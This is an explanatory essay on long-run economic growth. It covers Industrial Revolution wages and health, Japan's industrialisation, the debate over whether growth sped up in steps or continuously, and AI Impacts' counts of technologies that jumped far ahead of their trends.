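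Rinehart (2026) makes a simpler comparison in *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Britain's total output grew by 2.3% a year in its strongest years, when Charles Dickens and Karl Marx were writing in London, while America's grew by 2.2% a year from 2000 to 2025. Britain's population was growing by about 1.2% a year and America's has grown by about 0.8%, so output per person has risen somewhat faster in the recent American case.

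Rinehart's comparison is evidence against treating Victorian Britain as a case of very fast growth. It also means that a country can change its whole way of working while growing at an unremarkable rate, so ordinary growth figures today are weak evidence that nothing important is happening.

### Did workers gain?

Inventions could help a group of workers and then ruin them. When the spinning jenny made yarn cheap, handloom weavers had plenty of work and earned more, until other inventors mechanised weaving too. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) recounts how Friedrich Engels described both stages in the 1840s. The economic historian Robert Allen later used the term "Engels' pause" for a wider pattern, in which output per worker rose while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) stagnated until the mid-nineteenth century.

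Workers' real wages rose little between 1770 and 1820, mainly because output per worker also rose little. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) uses newer data to test another explanation, that factory owners and other rich people took the gains. Real wages rose by 12% over the period and output per worker by 16%, according to the paper's figures as reported by ITIF (2020), an American think tank that favours new technology. Wages did lag behind output, but not by much.

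A fifty-year average can hide very bad years. The Economics Observatory, a British website that explains economic research, describes a significant fall in real wages in the late eighteenth century, along with violent labour disputes. It dates the real rise in productivity growth to about 1820. Feinstein's wage estimates show only modest gains until the mid-1840s, so for roughly two decades output per worker grew faster than before while wages rose only slowly. This lag is the part of Engels' pause that the newer figures do not contradict.

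In *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), ITIF's founder, Robert Atkinson, calls the story that workers waited more than fifty years for any benefit "at best contested and, at worst, wrong". It is fair to call it contested, but a gain of 12% over half a century is less than a quarter of one per cent a year, which few workers could have noticed.

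Whether workers benefited also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Britain's population was growing faster than ever, which in earlier centuries would have pushed wages down. Crafts argues that slow wage growth was a good outcome under the circumstances. Joel Mokyr has estimated that without the Industrial Revolution, output per person could have been 20% lower in 1830 than in 1760. On that view, the machines helped workers long before wages rose, by keeping them from falling, although some weavers lost their trade to the machines.

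Health suffered in the industrial towns, which grew much faster than their drains and water supplies. Diseases such as cholera and typhus spread easily in crowded housing. In the 1840s, life expectancy at birth was around 40 years in England and Wales but below 30 in Manchester and Liverpool, largely because many more small children died there. Public works and regulation eventually ended the worst of this. John Snow traced a London cholera outbreak to a water pump in 1854, but Parliament did not pass its main Public Health Act until 1875, more than a century after Hargreaves patented the spinning jenny.

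The argument over living standards now extends well beyond factories. Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel, using wages, men's heights and death rates from around the world, claim that the rise of capitalism from about 1500 made most people's lives much worse. In *More on Degrowth*, Koyama (2026) calls their article an effective polemic but not serious scholarship. Koyama is not neutral either, having co-written a book that defends the opposite view, that most of humanity was already extremely poor before 1800. The two sides disagree partly about how poor most people were to begin with, and records from 1500 are much thinner than British records from 1800.

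### Harm first, benefits later?

David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argued in May 2026 that the agricultural and industrial revolutions eventually made people better off but first harmed the vast majority of those affected. Early farmers had worse health than foragers, and industrial workers faced dangerous factories, polluted air and disease. Manheim attributes this harm to inventions that increase production or help people organise, because they also make powerful groups more powerful, often at others' expense. Vaccines and modern sanitation did good almost from the start because they help people directly.

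Manheim speculates that AI could follow the same course more quickly. The bad period lasted about 10,000 years after the start of farming and about 100 after the start of industry, so with AI it might last about a year, though that could be long enough for a catastrophe. Two cases are far too few to establish such a trend, and Manheim admits that they cannot properly test the theory because they inspired it. Manheim also asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations, then whether each was plausibly harmful at first. The answer included arguments that all five were, but Manheim acknowledges that the question was leading.

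One reader objected that averages are the wrong measure, because farming allowed far more people to live, most of them presumably with lives worth living. Manheim replied that this is little comfort to people alive now who face worse lives. Another reader doubted that industry had caused all of the harms, since big cities had been deadly since Roman times and children had always worked. Manheim replied that the damage in places that industrialised early was very large and is well documented.

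A third objection was that modern institutions can handle a shock that would have overwhelmed older ones, as Norway has managed its oil wealth better than many poorer countries. Manheim thinks Norway did better mainly because oil is a smaller part of its economy, but agrees that institutions matter and that regulation ended the worst abuses of the factory age. This objection may be the most important for AI because, if it is right, the length of the bad period depends on how quickly governments respond.

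The claim about the "vast majority" is stronger for farming than for industry. Manheim writes that over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840, which cannot be right. In 1851, all industry, including small workshops, employed 46% of the workforce, which was only about half of the population. Displaced weavers and families in the worst towns clearly suffered. For the many people who still worked on farms, in shops or as servants, the evidence suggests stagnation more than harm.

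### Copying Britain

Britain had to invent industrial technology, but later countries could buy it. Japan is the clearest early example. In 1868 reformers overthrew the shogun, the military ruler, and governed in the name of the Meiji emperor. They sent officials to study America and Europe, hired foreign engineers and imported whole factories. In 1872 Japan opened its first railway, with British engineers and locomotives, and a state silk mill with French machinery. A large steam-powered cotton mill started up in Osaka in 1883. By 1897 Japan was exporting more cotton yarn than it imported.

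Japan's output per person also grew faster than early industrial Britain's had. According to the economist Angus Maddison's widely used estimates, Japan's rose by nearly 90% between 1870 and 1913, or about 1.5% a year, while Britain's took about 110 years to double, from 1760 to 1870. Japan grew fastest between 1950 and 1973, when it was catching up with America. Its output per person then rose by around 8% a year, a rate that no country at the technological frontier has come close to sustaining.

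Rapid industrialisation took more than the ability to copy existing technology. India had railways almost twenty years before Japan and cotton mills well before the one in Osaka, yet it industrialised much more slowly. Japan had its own government, which could raise taxes and choose what to import, while India was under British rule. Many Japanese people could also already read when industrialisation began. Even so, well over half of Japan's workforce was still in farming in 1913, so there too, growth in a few modern industries raised the output of the whole economy only slowly.

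Japan's industrialisation was more abrupt than Britain's, judged by how much changed within one lifetime. Someone born in Japan in 1850 grew up under a shogun, in a country without railways, and was about 55 when Japanese battleships, most of them built in Britain, destroyed the Russian fleet at Tsushima. Britain is therefore a poor guide to how fast a technology can spread once it works. Farming also took a long time to develop but arrived faster in places that got it from elsewhere, though in Denmark the incoming farmers largely replaced the locals, whereas the Japanese imported machines without being displaced.

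## Has economic growth sped up in steps or continuously?

World output grew faster after the farming revolution than before it, and faster again after the Industrial Revolution. Economists disagree about whether these were two separate jumps or parts of one long acceleration. If growth sped up in steps, it could stay near today's rate for a long time and then jump. If it sped up continuously, because a bigger economy produces more new ideas, further acceleration is normal and the steady growth of recent decades needs an explanation.

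### Where the numbers come from

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so economists estimate it by multiplying a guess at the population by a guess at output per person. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) estimates output in 10,000 BC at 1.6 billion dollars by multiplying 4 million people by 400 dollars a year each, Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence at 1990 prices. Because economies were Malthusian, nearly all the growth in such a series before 1800 is population growth.

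Most of the early population figures come from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. In a passage quoted in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), they write that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) traces one widely used set of estimates, for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, to a single speculative paragraph in a decades-old book. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a review for the website of the book *What We Owe the Future*, compares six population datasets and describes the method behind all of them as "educated guess-work".

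The datasets seldom differ by more than 30%, but the researchers who compiled them copied and adjusted one another's figures. The economist Brad DeLong, in a paper hosted by Equitable Growth, warns that agreement between the datasets does not make them correct. A database that climate modellers use lists a possible error of 1% for 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

The table below uses economist Michael Kremer's figures, which Jones (1999) lists in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* and DeLong also reports. The growth rates and doubling times are calculated from these figures.

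| Period | World population (millions) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 0.004% | 15,500 years |
| 5000 BC–AD 1 | 5 to 170 | 0.07% | 980 years |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 1,560 years |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% | 730 years |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% | 330 years |
| 1750–1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.51% | 140 years |
| 1850–1950 | 1,200 to 2,500 | 0.73% | 94 years |

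Growth clearly sped up after 1500. Whether it sped up before then depends on a few uncertain population estimates, above all the one for AD 1. If 170 million people were alive that year, population doubled about every 1,850 years before it and about every 1,130 years from then until 1500, so growth sped up. If the true figure was 50% higher, at 255 million, the doubling times become about 1,670 years before and 2,040 years after, so growth slowed down.

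Income figures are no more reliable. Maddison estimates that world income per person fell slightly between AD 1 and 1000, from $467 to $453, while DeLong's method, which infers income from population growth, gives a rise from $404 to $494. DeLong (1998) also multiplies income growth since 1800 by an extra factor of four, "somewhat arbitrarily", because about three-quarters of modern spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. This adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth since 1800 and makes the Industrial Revolution look more like a break from earlier growth. Roodman omits the adjustment because goods also became better and more varied before 1800, and nobody knows by how much.

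### Hanson's three speeds

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides economic growth over the last two million years into a few modes, each with its own constant doubling time. A new mode begins as a tiny, fast-growing part of the old economy. Farming might at first feed one person in ten thousand, so its growth hardly affects the total. But farming doubles so much faster than hunting that it eventually becomes the larger part, and the whole economy then grows at farming's speed.

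Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, fitted two versions of this idea to DeLong's output series, after replacing its oldest population figures. The simpler version adds the modes together. It needs four of them to fit well, and one of the four has no obvious meaning:

| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred version | Becomes the largest part (preferred version) |
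|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

Hanson's preferred version doesn't need the unnamed mode because it lets each changeover be sudden or gradual. It combines an old economy x and a new one y as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), which is an ordinary sum when a is 1. A higher value of a makes the switch sharper, and a value near zero makes it very slow. In the best fit, a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied better tools to farmers.

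Farming counts as the sudden change here because the hunting economy before it grew so slowly. Near Eastern cereals took about three thousand years to domesticate, which is little more than 1% of the time that the hunting economy took to double.

Hanson then asks how fast the economy would grow in a further mode if growth sped up by as much as it did in earlier ones. In the preferred version, farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years (about 2,300 days) by these ratios gives new doubling times of 9 and 16 days. Hanson takes a third ratio from biology. Before humans, the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, and the hunting economy grew roughly 150 times as fast, which gives a doubling time of about 15 days. So the world economy would double every one to three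 weeks. If such a mode first became noticeable in 2041, output would grow by a larger factor over the next six years than it had in the previous two million.

These estimates are close together, but only two of the three ratios concern economies, and Hanson concedes that brain size is not directly comparable. The simple sum fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, and it gives next doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. A four-year doubling time means growth of about 19% a year, which is below the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth. Hanson's estimates from the same data therefore range from nine days to four years.

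Hanson's dates for the next growth mode are even weaker. They assume that each mode lasts until it has doubled the economy about as many times as an earlier mode did, which was 8.9 times for hunting and 7.6 for farming. Industry had already doubled it more than 9.2 times, so this rule dated the next mode to 1976 or 1996, both in the past when Hanson was writing. Counting only the doublings that occur while a mode is the largest part of the economy gave 2067 or 2075 instead.

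To test both versions, Hanson refitted them using only data up to 1900. The simple sum then forecast that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred version forecast only 22-fold growth, because it put the full arrival of industry around 2060. In that version, growth is also still climbing towards one doubling every 6.3 years, or nearly 12% a year, but the world economy took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. The preferred version may fit poorly partly because countries industrialised at different times, which blurs the change in world totals.

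The other end of the series also has a problem. Hanson's growth curve for the hunting mode passes through Kenneth Weiss's estimate of half a million people about 750,000 years ago. Roodman redid Weiss's calculation with the same inputs and got nearly 10 million. If that is right, the population was larger then than in 10,000 BC, so it did not double steadily every 224,000 years.

In the abstract of a later version, Hanson keeps both fits and the roughly hundredfold speed-ups but is more cautious about the next growth mode. He now writes only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time "measured in days, not years".

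### More people, more ideas

The main alternative explains growth without separate modes. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, argues that more people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people.

The argument takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose everyone has the same small chance of thinking of something useful. An idea is unlike a plough, because everyone can use it at once, so twice as many people means technology improves twice as fast. With A for the level of technology, P for population and g for a constant:

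growth rate of A = g × P

Land is limited, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Suppose, as an example, that output is A × √P. Output per person is then A ÷ √P. In a Malthusian economy this always returns to subsistence, which means that √P has to rise in step with A, and P in step with A². A 1% improvement in technology therefore supports about 2% more people:

growth rate of P = 2g × P

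When population doubles, its growth rate doubles too. A different exponent would change the 2 but not the conclusion.

Independent evidence supports the Malthusian step. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries before industrialisation and found that better technology led to larger populations, not richer ones. Kremer tested whether more people produce more ideas by comparing societies isolated from one another, such as those of Eurasia, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania after seas rose at the end of the last ice age. Those that started with more people made faster technological progress. However, there are only a handful of these cases, and the larger landmasses also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

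Roodman generalises Kremer's result and applies it to gross world product (GWP), written y:

growth rate of y = s × yᴮ

Here s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If B is 0, the economy grows at a constant rate. Growth is superexponential whenever B is above 0. In Kremer's model B is 1, so the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimates that B is about 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%.

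The equation implies that output becomes infinite in a finite time if B is above zero. Each time y doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2ᴮ, so the next doubling takes 2⁻ᴮ times as long as the last, or 68% as long when B is 0.55. GWP doubled in the 19 years between 2000 and 2019. By this rule, the next doublings would take about 13, 9, 6 and 4 years, and so on. Although there are infinitely many of them, together they would take only 41 years, so output would be infinite by 2060. In general, if the first doubling takes T years, all of them together take T ÷ (1 − 2⁻ᴮ) years. A smaller B makes this total longer but still finite. At 0.1, it is about 15 times the length of the first doubling. If B is exactly zero, every doubling takes equally long and output never becomes infinite.

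The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had noticed this in 1960. They fitted a curve of the same kind to 2,000 years of population figures and announced, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. But population growth began to slow within a decade.

Roodman's full model adds random shocks, such as plagues or lucky inventions, whose effects carry forward. Chance greatly affects when growth takes off. In one set of twenty simulated histories, all starting from the real figure for 10,000 BC, one economy took off by 3000 BC, while others had not by AD 5000. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Other choices of data move the median to 2041 or 2060. When Roodman used DeLong's series and stopped in 2000, the median was 2022.

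The estimate of B also depends on the method. For population, Kremer's own regressions give 1.03 or more, and Roodman's technique gives about half that. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that the growth rate in DeLong's data rises roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, which would make B about 1.

Roodman does not expect infinite output, because ideas take time to spread and the earth receives a limited amount of energy from the sun. When he gave a related model a stock of natural resources for growth to use up, simulated output rose sharply and then collapsed to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be much less stable than two centuries of fairly even growth suggest.

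The model can also be used to test whether the Industrial Revolution was a break with the past. Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700 and simulated what might follow. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though Roodman refitted the model each time with data up to the previous date. Three such results in a row would be unlikely if growth had been following the equation. So even the best-developed model of continuous acceleration underpredicts output during the Industrial Revolution, which makes that period look more like a step. Since 1990, output has repeatedly been lower than the model predicts.

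### Why the acceleration stopped

Kremer's feedback depends on richer societies having more people, as they did in Malthusian economies. During industrialisation, output began to grow faster than population could, so incomes rose. Then birth rates fell, most of all in the richest countries. The worldwide average fell from 4.97 children per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

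Demographers call this the demographic transition. One leading explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents did better by having fewer children and spending more on each. Before that, new technology had led parents to have more children.

The equation that tied P to A² no longer holds. Output can keep rising without population growth, so it no longer speeds up the supply of new ideas by adding people. The Slate Star Codex post *1960* describes the result as a singularity that was "cancelled". Until about 1960, the time the world economy took to double had been falling in a nearly straight line that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century.

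Falling birth rates may not be the whole explanation. A rich society can turn output into ideas without having more children, by training more of its people as scientists and giving them better equipment. Rich countries have done a lot of this, and in Roodman's theoretical models it is enough to keep growth accelerating. Yet growth has not accelerated, perhaps because new ideas have become harder to find. Economists have no equally simple theory of why growth per person in the leading economies has been so steady. Forecasters are interested in AI because higher output no longer leads to more people, and AI might supply ideas without population growth.

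### Was there a long acceleration at all?

Garfinkel doubts that economic growth accelerated over a long period. Growth rose around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this rise continued an older trend. A single change, which Garfinkel calls a phase transition, fits the evidence at least as well.

Part of the case is that the data are poor. When Garfinkel fitted an equation like Roodman's to population figures up to 1700, the estimate of B fell between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean steady growth before industrialisation, and values high enough for rapid acceleration. Some archaeologists' radiocarbon counts suggest that population surged in particular regions after intensive farming began there, but the surges came at different times and the counts are open to dispute.

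Garfinkel also thinks that Kremer's model gets the causes of early growth wrong. In China between about AD 200 and 1800, much of the growth seems to have come from new crops, land reclamation and larger markets, with better machines playing a small part. China also had roughly 30 times as many people as Britain just before industrialisation, so if population mattered most, it is odd that Britain produced so many of the key inventions. More recently, South Korea's growth rate may have been about ten times North Korea's for long periods, which population hardly explains. Taken literally, the model implies that if there had been as many foragers in 10,000 BC as there are people today, they would soon have been innovating much faster than people do now, though Garfinkel admits that this stretches the theory unfairly.

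Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong thing, namely whether growth rises in proportion to the size of the economy (a B of 1). Any B above zero gives accelerating growth that reaches infinity, so evidence against a B of 1 does not settle whether history suggests growth of that kind. Garfinkel accepted the criticism and agreed that his document had mixed the two questions.

Roodman also objected that models with steps lack a theory. Read literally, Hanson's sum implies that the beginnings of every later revolution already existed two million years ago but were too small to notice. Other models produce steps differently. In some, a modern sector becomes worth starting only once technology reaches a certain level. Day and Walter's *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* describes societies that pass through several phases and can switch between them or collapse. Jones uses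 a single set of equations to produce thousands of years of flat living standards followed by a dramatic rise, so a sharp bend in the record does not prove that the underlying process changed.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Garfinkel that the population figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but pointed out that discarding them removes evidence both for and against smooth acceleration. They seem to show faster growth than in earlier millennia, but slower growth than a smooth acceleration would produce. The remaining data show very slow growth in the distant past and obvious acceleration since 1500. Christiano thinks a single accelerating process is the simpler explanation, because a model with three separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust and should fit better even if it is wrong.

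Garfinkel answered that the data since 1500 cannot show whether growth sped up in steps or continuously, because a phase transition lasting a few centuries would also look like acceleration while it was happening. Some of the early growth may also have been luck, since potatoes and maize from the Americas helped feed a population surge in Europe and Asia that no model of growth based on ideas would have predicted.

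They also disagreed about causes. Garfinkel listed seven ways in which industrial societies differ from farming ones, including fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. Christiano replied that a long list makes a sudden change less likely, since seven things changing at different times would add up to a gradual change. A step requires something that makes them change together. Garfinkel's best candidate is a chain of causes that the historian Robert Allen proposed. Growing trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth building, and the machines led to more systematic invention. This could explain why several changes happened together, though Garfinkel never finds such explanations quite satisfying.

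Garfinkel's argument is stronger on the data. The premodern figures are too poor to support a precise curve, and small revisions to them reverse the apparent pattern. But Christiano is right that this does not show growth sped up in steps, since the evidence for a distinct farming mode is just as poor. Karnofsky discusses the dispute in *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, and still judges the past to be a reasonable though ambiguous fit with acceleration.

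Among the alternatives, Garfinkel favours a messier one than Hanson's, in which growth in each era may have followed no neat curve but stayed below a rough ceiling imposed by that era's way of life. Garfinkel also mentions that growth may have slowed during each era until a breakthrough revived it. The economic historian Anton Howes, in the same discussion, observed that the gains from any single improvement eventually run out. Tractors, for example, help the first farms that buy them a great deal and later ones less, until every farm has one. Growth looks smooth because many such improvements arrive close together.

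Newer work on modern economies gives this some support. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity tends to rise by equal amounts, such as from 100 to 102 to 104, rather than by equal percentages. If so, its percentage growth slowly declines unless the increments grow. That would count against both steady acceleration and Hanson's central assumption of constant percentage growth within a mode, but it would still allow occasional jumps.

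### What holds on every view

Nobody in this debate thinks growth has had one natural rate throughout history, and errors in the data could not explain the differences. Even if the population in 1750 was 50% larger than usually estimated, it would still have grown by about 0.4% a year over the next two centuries, about nine times its average rate since 10,000 BC. People who expect growth to stay near its present rate indefinitely therefore need a reason other than long-run history.

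A further acceleration is possible on every view, though the odds differ. Roodman's equation makes it almost certain, but the equation has been over-predicting growth for decades. Garfinkel suggests that someone fully convinced of the step view should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, since there have already been two, but that jump could be thousands of years away. Christiano, who favours continuous acceleration, thinks history alone supports only a "maybe, maybe not" and bases the rest of his judgement on present technology.

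The precise forecasts are unreliable. Hanson's dates range from 1976 to the next century and Roodman's from 2022 to 2060, and the doubling time of one to three weeks depends on choosing one of two almost equally good fits to the data.

The largest remaining disagreement is about how to measure the wait between jumps. The naive count of one jump every 5,000 years uses calendar time. Christiano would count doublings of output instead, because a fast-growing economy changes more in a given time. Hanson's hunting and farming modes each lasted for roughly eight doublings. At the present pace of one doubling every 19 years, eight doublings take about 150 years, and the industrial economy has already had more than nine. If past growth was as irregular as Garfinkel suspects, there is no good way to choose between the two measures from the historical record.

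## How often does a technology jump far ahead of its trend?

World output reflects thousands of technologies, so a sudden advance in one of them may hardly register, as with cotton in eighteenth-century Britain. Single technologies sometimes leap far ahead of their trends. AI Impacts found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once. Only about a third of the trends it examined contained such a jump, and it had chosen trends that looked likely to have one. Measures of AI ability have sped up since 2024, but none has jumped nearly that far.

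### Counting the jumps

The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped ahead of their trends. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. They then had to choose a measure for each case they took up. For the cotton gin, which pulls the seeds out of cotton, they could use the pounds cleaned per worker per day or the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth. They often chose whatever had usable data. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, though one summary of the work also gives the number as 37.

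They sized each jump in years of earlier progress. For a technology that improves by a steady percentage, the calculation is:

size of jump = (doublings since the last record × earlier doubling time) − years since the last record

Because of the subtraction, a technology that stands still for a century and then catches up all at once does not count as a jump. AI Impacts calls a jump "large" if it is worth at least 100 years, and "robust" if a researcher judged that the new record clearly broke with an established trend. That is hard to judge when the earlier data are sparse or erratic. For example, two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each look like a jump of over a thousand years, but the historical records are so thin that they may omit other machines.

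Ten events passed both tests. The sizes below come from AI Impacts, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes each case.

| Year | Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
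| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Atomic bomb | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 |
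| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Warmest temperature for superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. The average trend had 0.001 of these jumps a year, or about a 0.1% chance of one in any given year, but they supplied 14% of its total progress. The chance that AI will jump next year corresponds to the 0.1% figure. The chance that a particular advance, such as the step from assisting scientists to replacing them, will come during a jump is closer to 14%, because a single jump accounts for so much progress.

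Because the researchers went looking for sudden progress, these figures are at best upper bounds for technologies in general. Other factors lower the count, since some trends cover only short periods and poor data may hide jumps in others. The printing press, for instance, is not on the list, partly because figures for book production are available only every fifty or a hundred years. Even allowing for the selection, Grace thought large jumps were more common than she had expected.

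### The atomic bomb, worked through

Engineers rate an explosive by the mass of TNT that would do the same work as one kilogram of it. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* tracks this rating from early gunpowder, around AD 800, to the best chemical explosive of 1942. The rating rose from about 0.5 to about 2 in that time, doubling about once every 570 years. Fat Man, the atomic bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, had a rating of about 4,500, even counting the weight of its casing. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes a little over 11 doublings, which would have taken about 6,400 years at the old rate. AI Impacts uses more exact figures and gets about 7,000 years.

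The number of years is only a rough measure because it depends heavily on the assumed trend. If explosives had been improving by equal amounts instead of equal percentages, the same rounded figures would give more than three million years. When earlier progress is very slow, any big advance equals an enormous number of years at the earlier rate. But no plausible trend through the chemical explosives comes close to 4,500 in 1945.

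By cost, though, the jump disappears:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, including development | $111,000 |
| American weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

The evidence for this is weak. The cost of one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission guessed 25 million dollars when asked just before take-off what the bomb was worth. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the explosive material, so a conventional bomb ready to drop would have cost more. At most, the figures suggest that early atomic bombs were not dramatically cheaper per unit of explosive power than conventional explosives. They also leave out much of what made the bomb important, since a single aircraft could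 now destroy a city.

### Why trends jump

The bomb drew on a new kind of energy. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, whereas fission splits the nucleus, which releases millions of times as much per kilogram of fuel. AI Impacts thinks this difference explains the jump better than the chain reaction, a common explanation, which needs a minimum mass of material before it will run.

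AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* infers that people also discovered the bomb after it had already become worth building, so there was no long period when they knew about it but could afford only small steps. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that even most physicists did not think nuclear weapons were possible until a few years before the first bombs. Once they did, the project seemed worth a significant share of national income. The United States then spent roughly $23 billion in today's dollars in a few years, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

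Scarcity may have mattered too. Engineers usually build a poor first version and improve it, but uranium and plutonium were so hard to produce that the bomb's designers had little reason to make a practice device that was useless as a weapon. The first laser, by contrast, was of little practical use, even though lasers had at least as great a physical advantage over older light sources as the atomic bomb had over TNT. Lasers were cheap to build, so their designers could start with a poor version and improve it.

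Some jumps occur when steady progress crosses a threshold that had hidden it. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed ocean liners did not average across the Atlantic until around 1909. If it could have made the crossing, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could barely cross a field. Aircraft got faster over the next sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic speed record, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, they flew about four times as fast as the best liner, and the record reflected all those years of progress at once. The airspeed record itself has no such threshold, and AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years in it between 1903 and 1976, a jump of 19 years.

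Intercontinental missiles had an even stricter threshold. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so it must start very fast to travel far. Crossing the Atlantic takes about 7,000 knots, while the fastest aircraft able to carry a load across in the mid-1950s managed a few hundred. The first missile to make the distance had to break the speed record for crossings by a huge margin. Grace points out that anyone watching rocket speeds could have predicted this jump, though not from the record for Atlantic crossings alone.

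Other jumps happened on measures that few people were trying to improve. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its holds were never full and it lost money for years. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and the great height its shells reached was a side effect. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Total transatlantic cable capacity, which is closer to what telegraph companies were selling, grew smoothly in the decades for which AI Impacts had data.

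The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years each. The other 22 trends averaged 0.7. There is an economic reason to expect this. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second. Gunsmiths would spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and the first such gun would be far better but also far more expensive. Bullet speed would jump, but value for money would hardly change. The atomic bomb fits this account, but it is only one case, and its cost figures are doubtful. The argument also fails if nobody foresees the payoff.

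### After the jump

A jump is often the start of faster progress. In 15 of the 38 trends, Grace noticed at least one sharp change in the rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by about 0.4 degrees a year before the jump in 1987, and rose by 5.7 degrees a year after it. The brightest artificial lights improved by half a percent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years, mostly because of lasers. A new method usually has many easy improvements left, whereas people have already made most of the easy improvements to the old one.

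Part of the pattern may come from the way AI Impacts measured jumps. Its researchers generally kept using the old trend until the third point on a new one. If a technology begins to improve faster without any leap, its first two records on the steeper path can look like jumps when data are sparse. Grace describes the finding as a quick observation that needs checking. The pattern also has clear exceptions. Egyptian builders went from Djoser's 62.5-metre pyramid to one of 146.5 metres in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Nobody built a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

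### A second count

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by using Wikipedia's history of technology, a list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere went through 50 technologies, mostly by reading their Wikipedia articles, and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the jumps seemed big. Sempere guessed that a third of those would pass tests as strict as AI Impacts', which leaves 4 of the 50 technologies, or roughly 10%.

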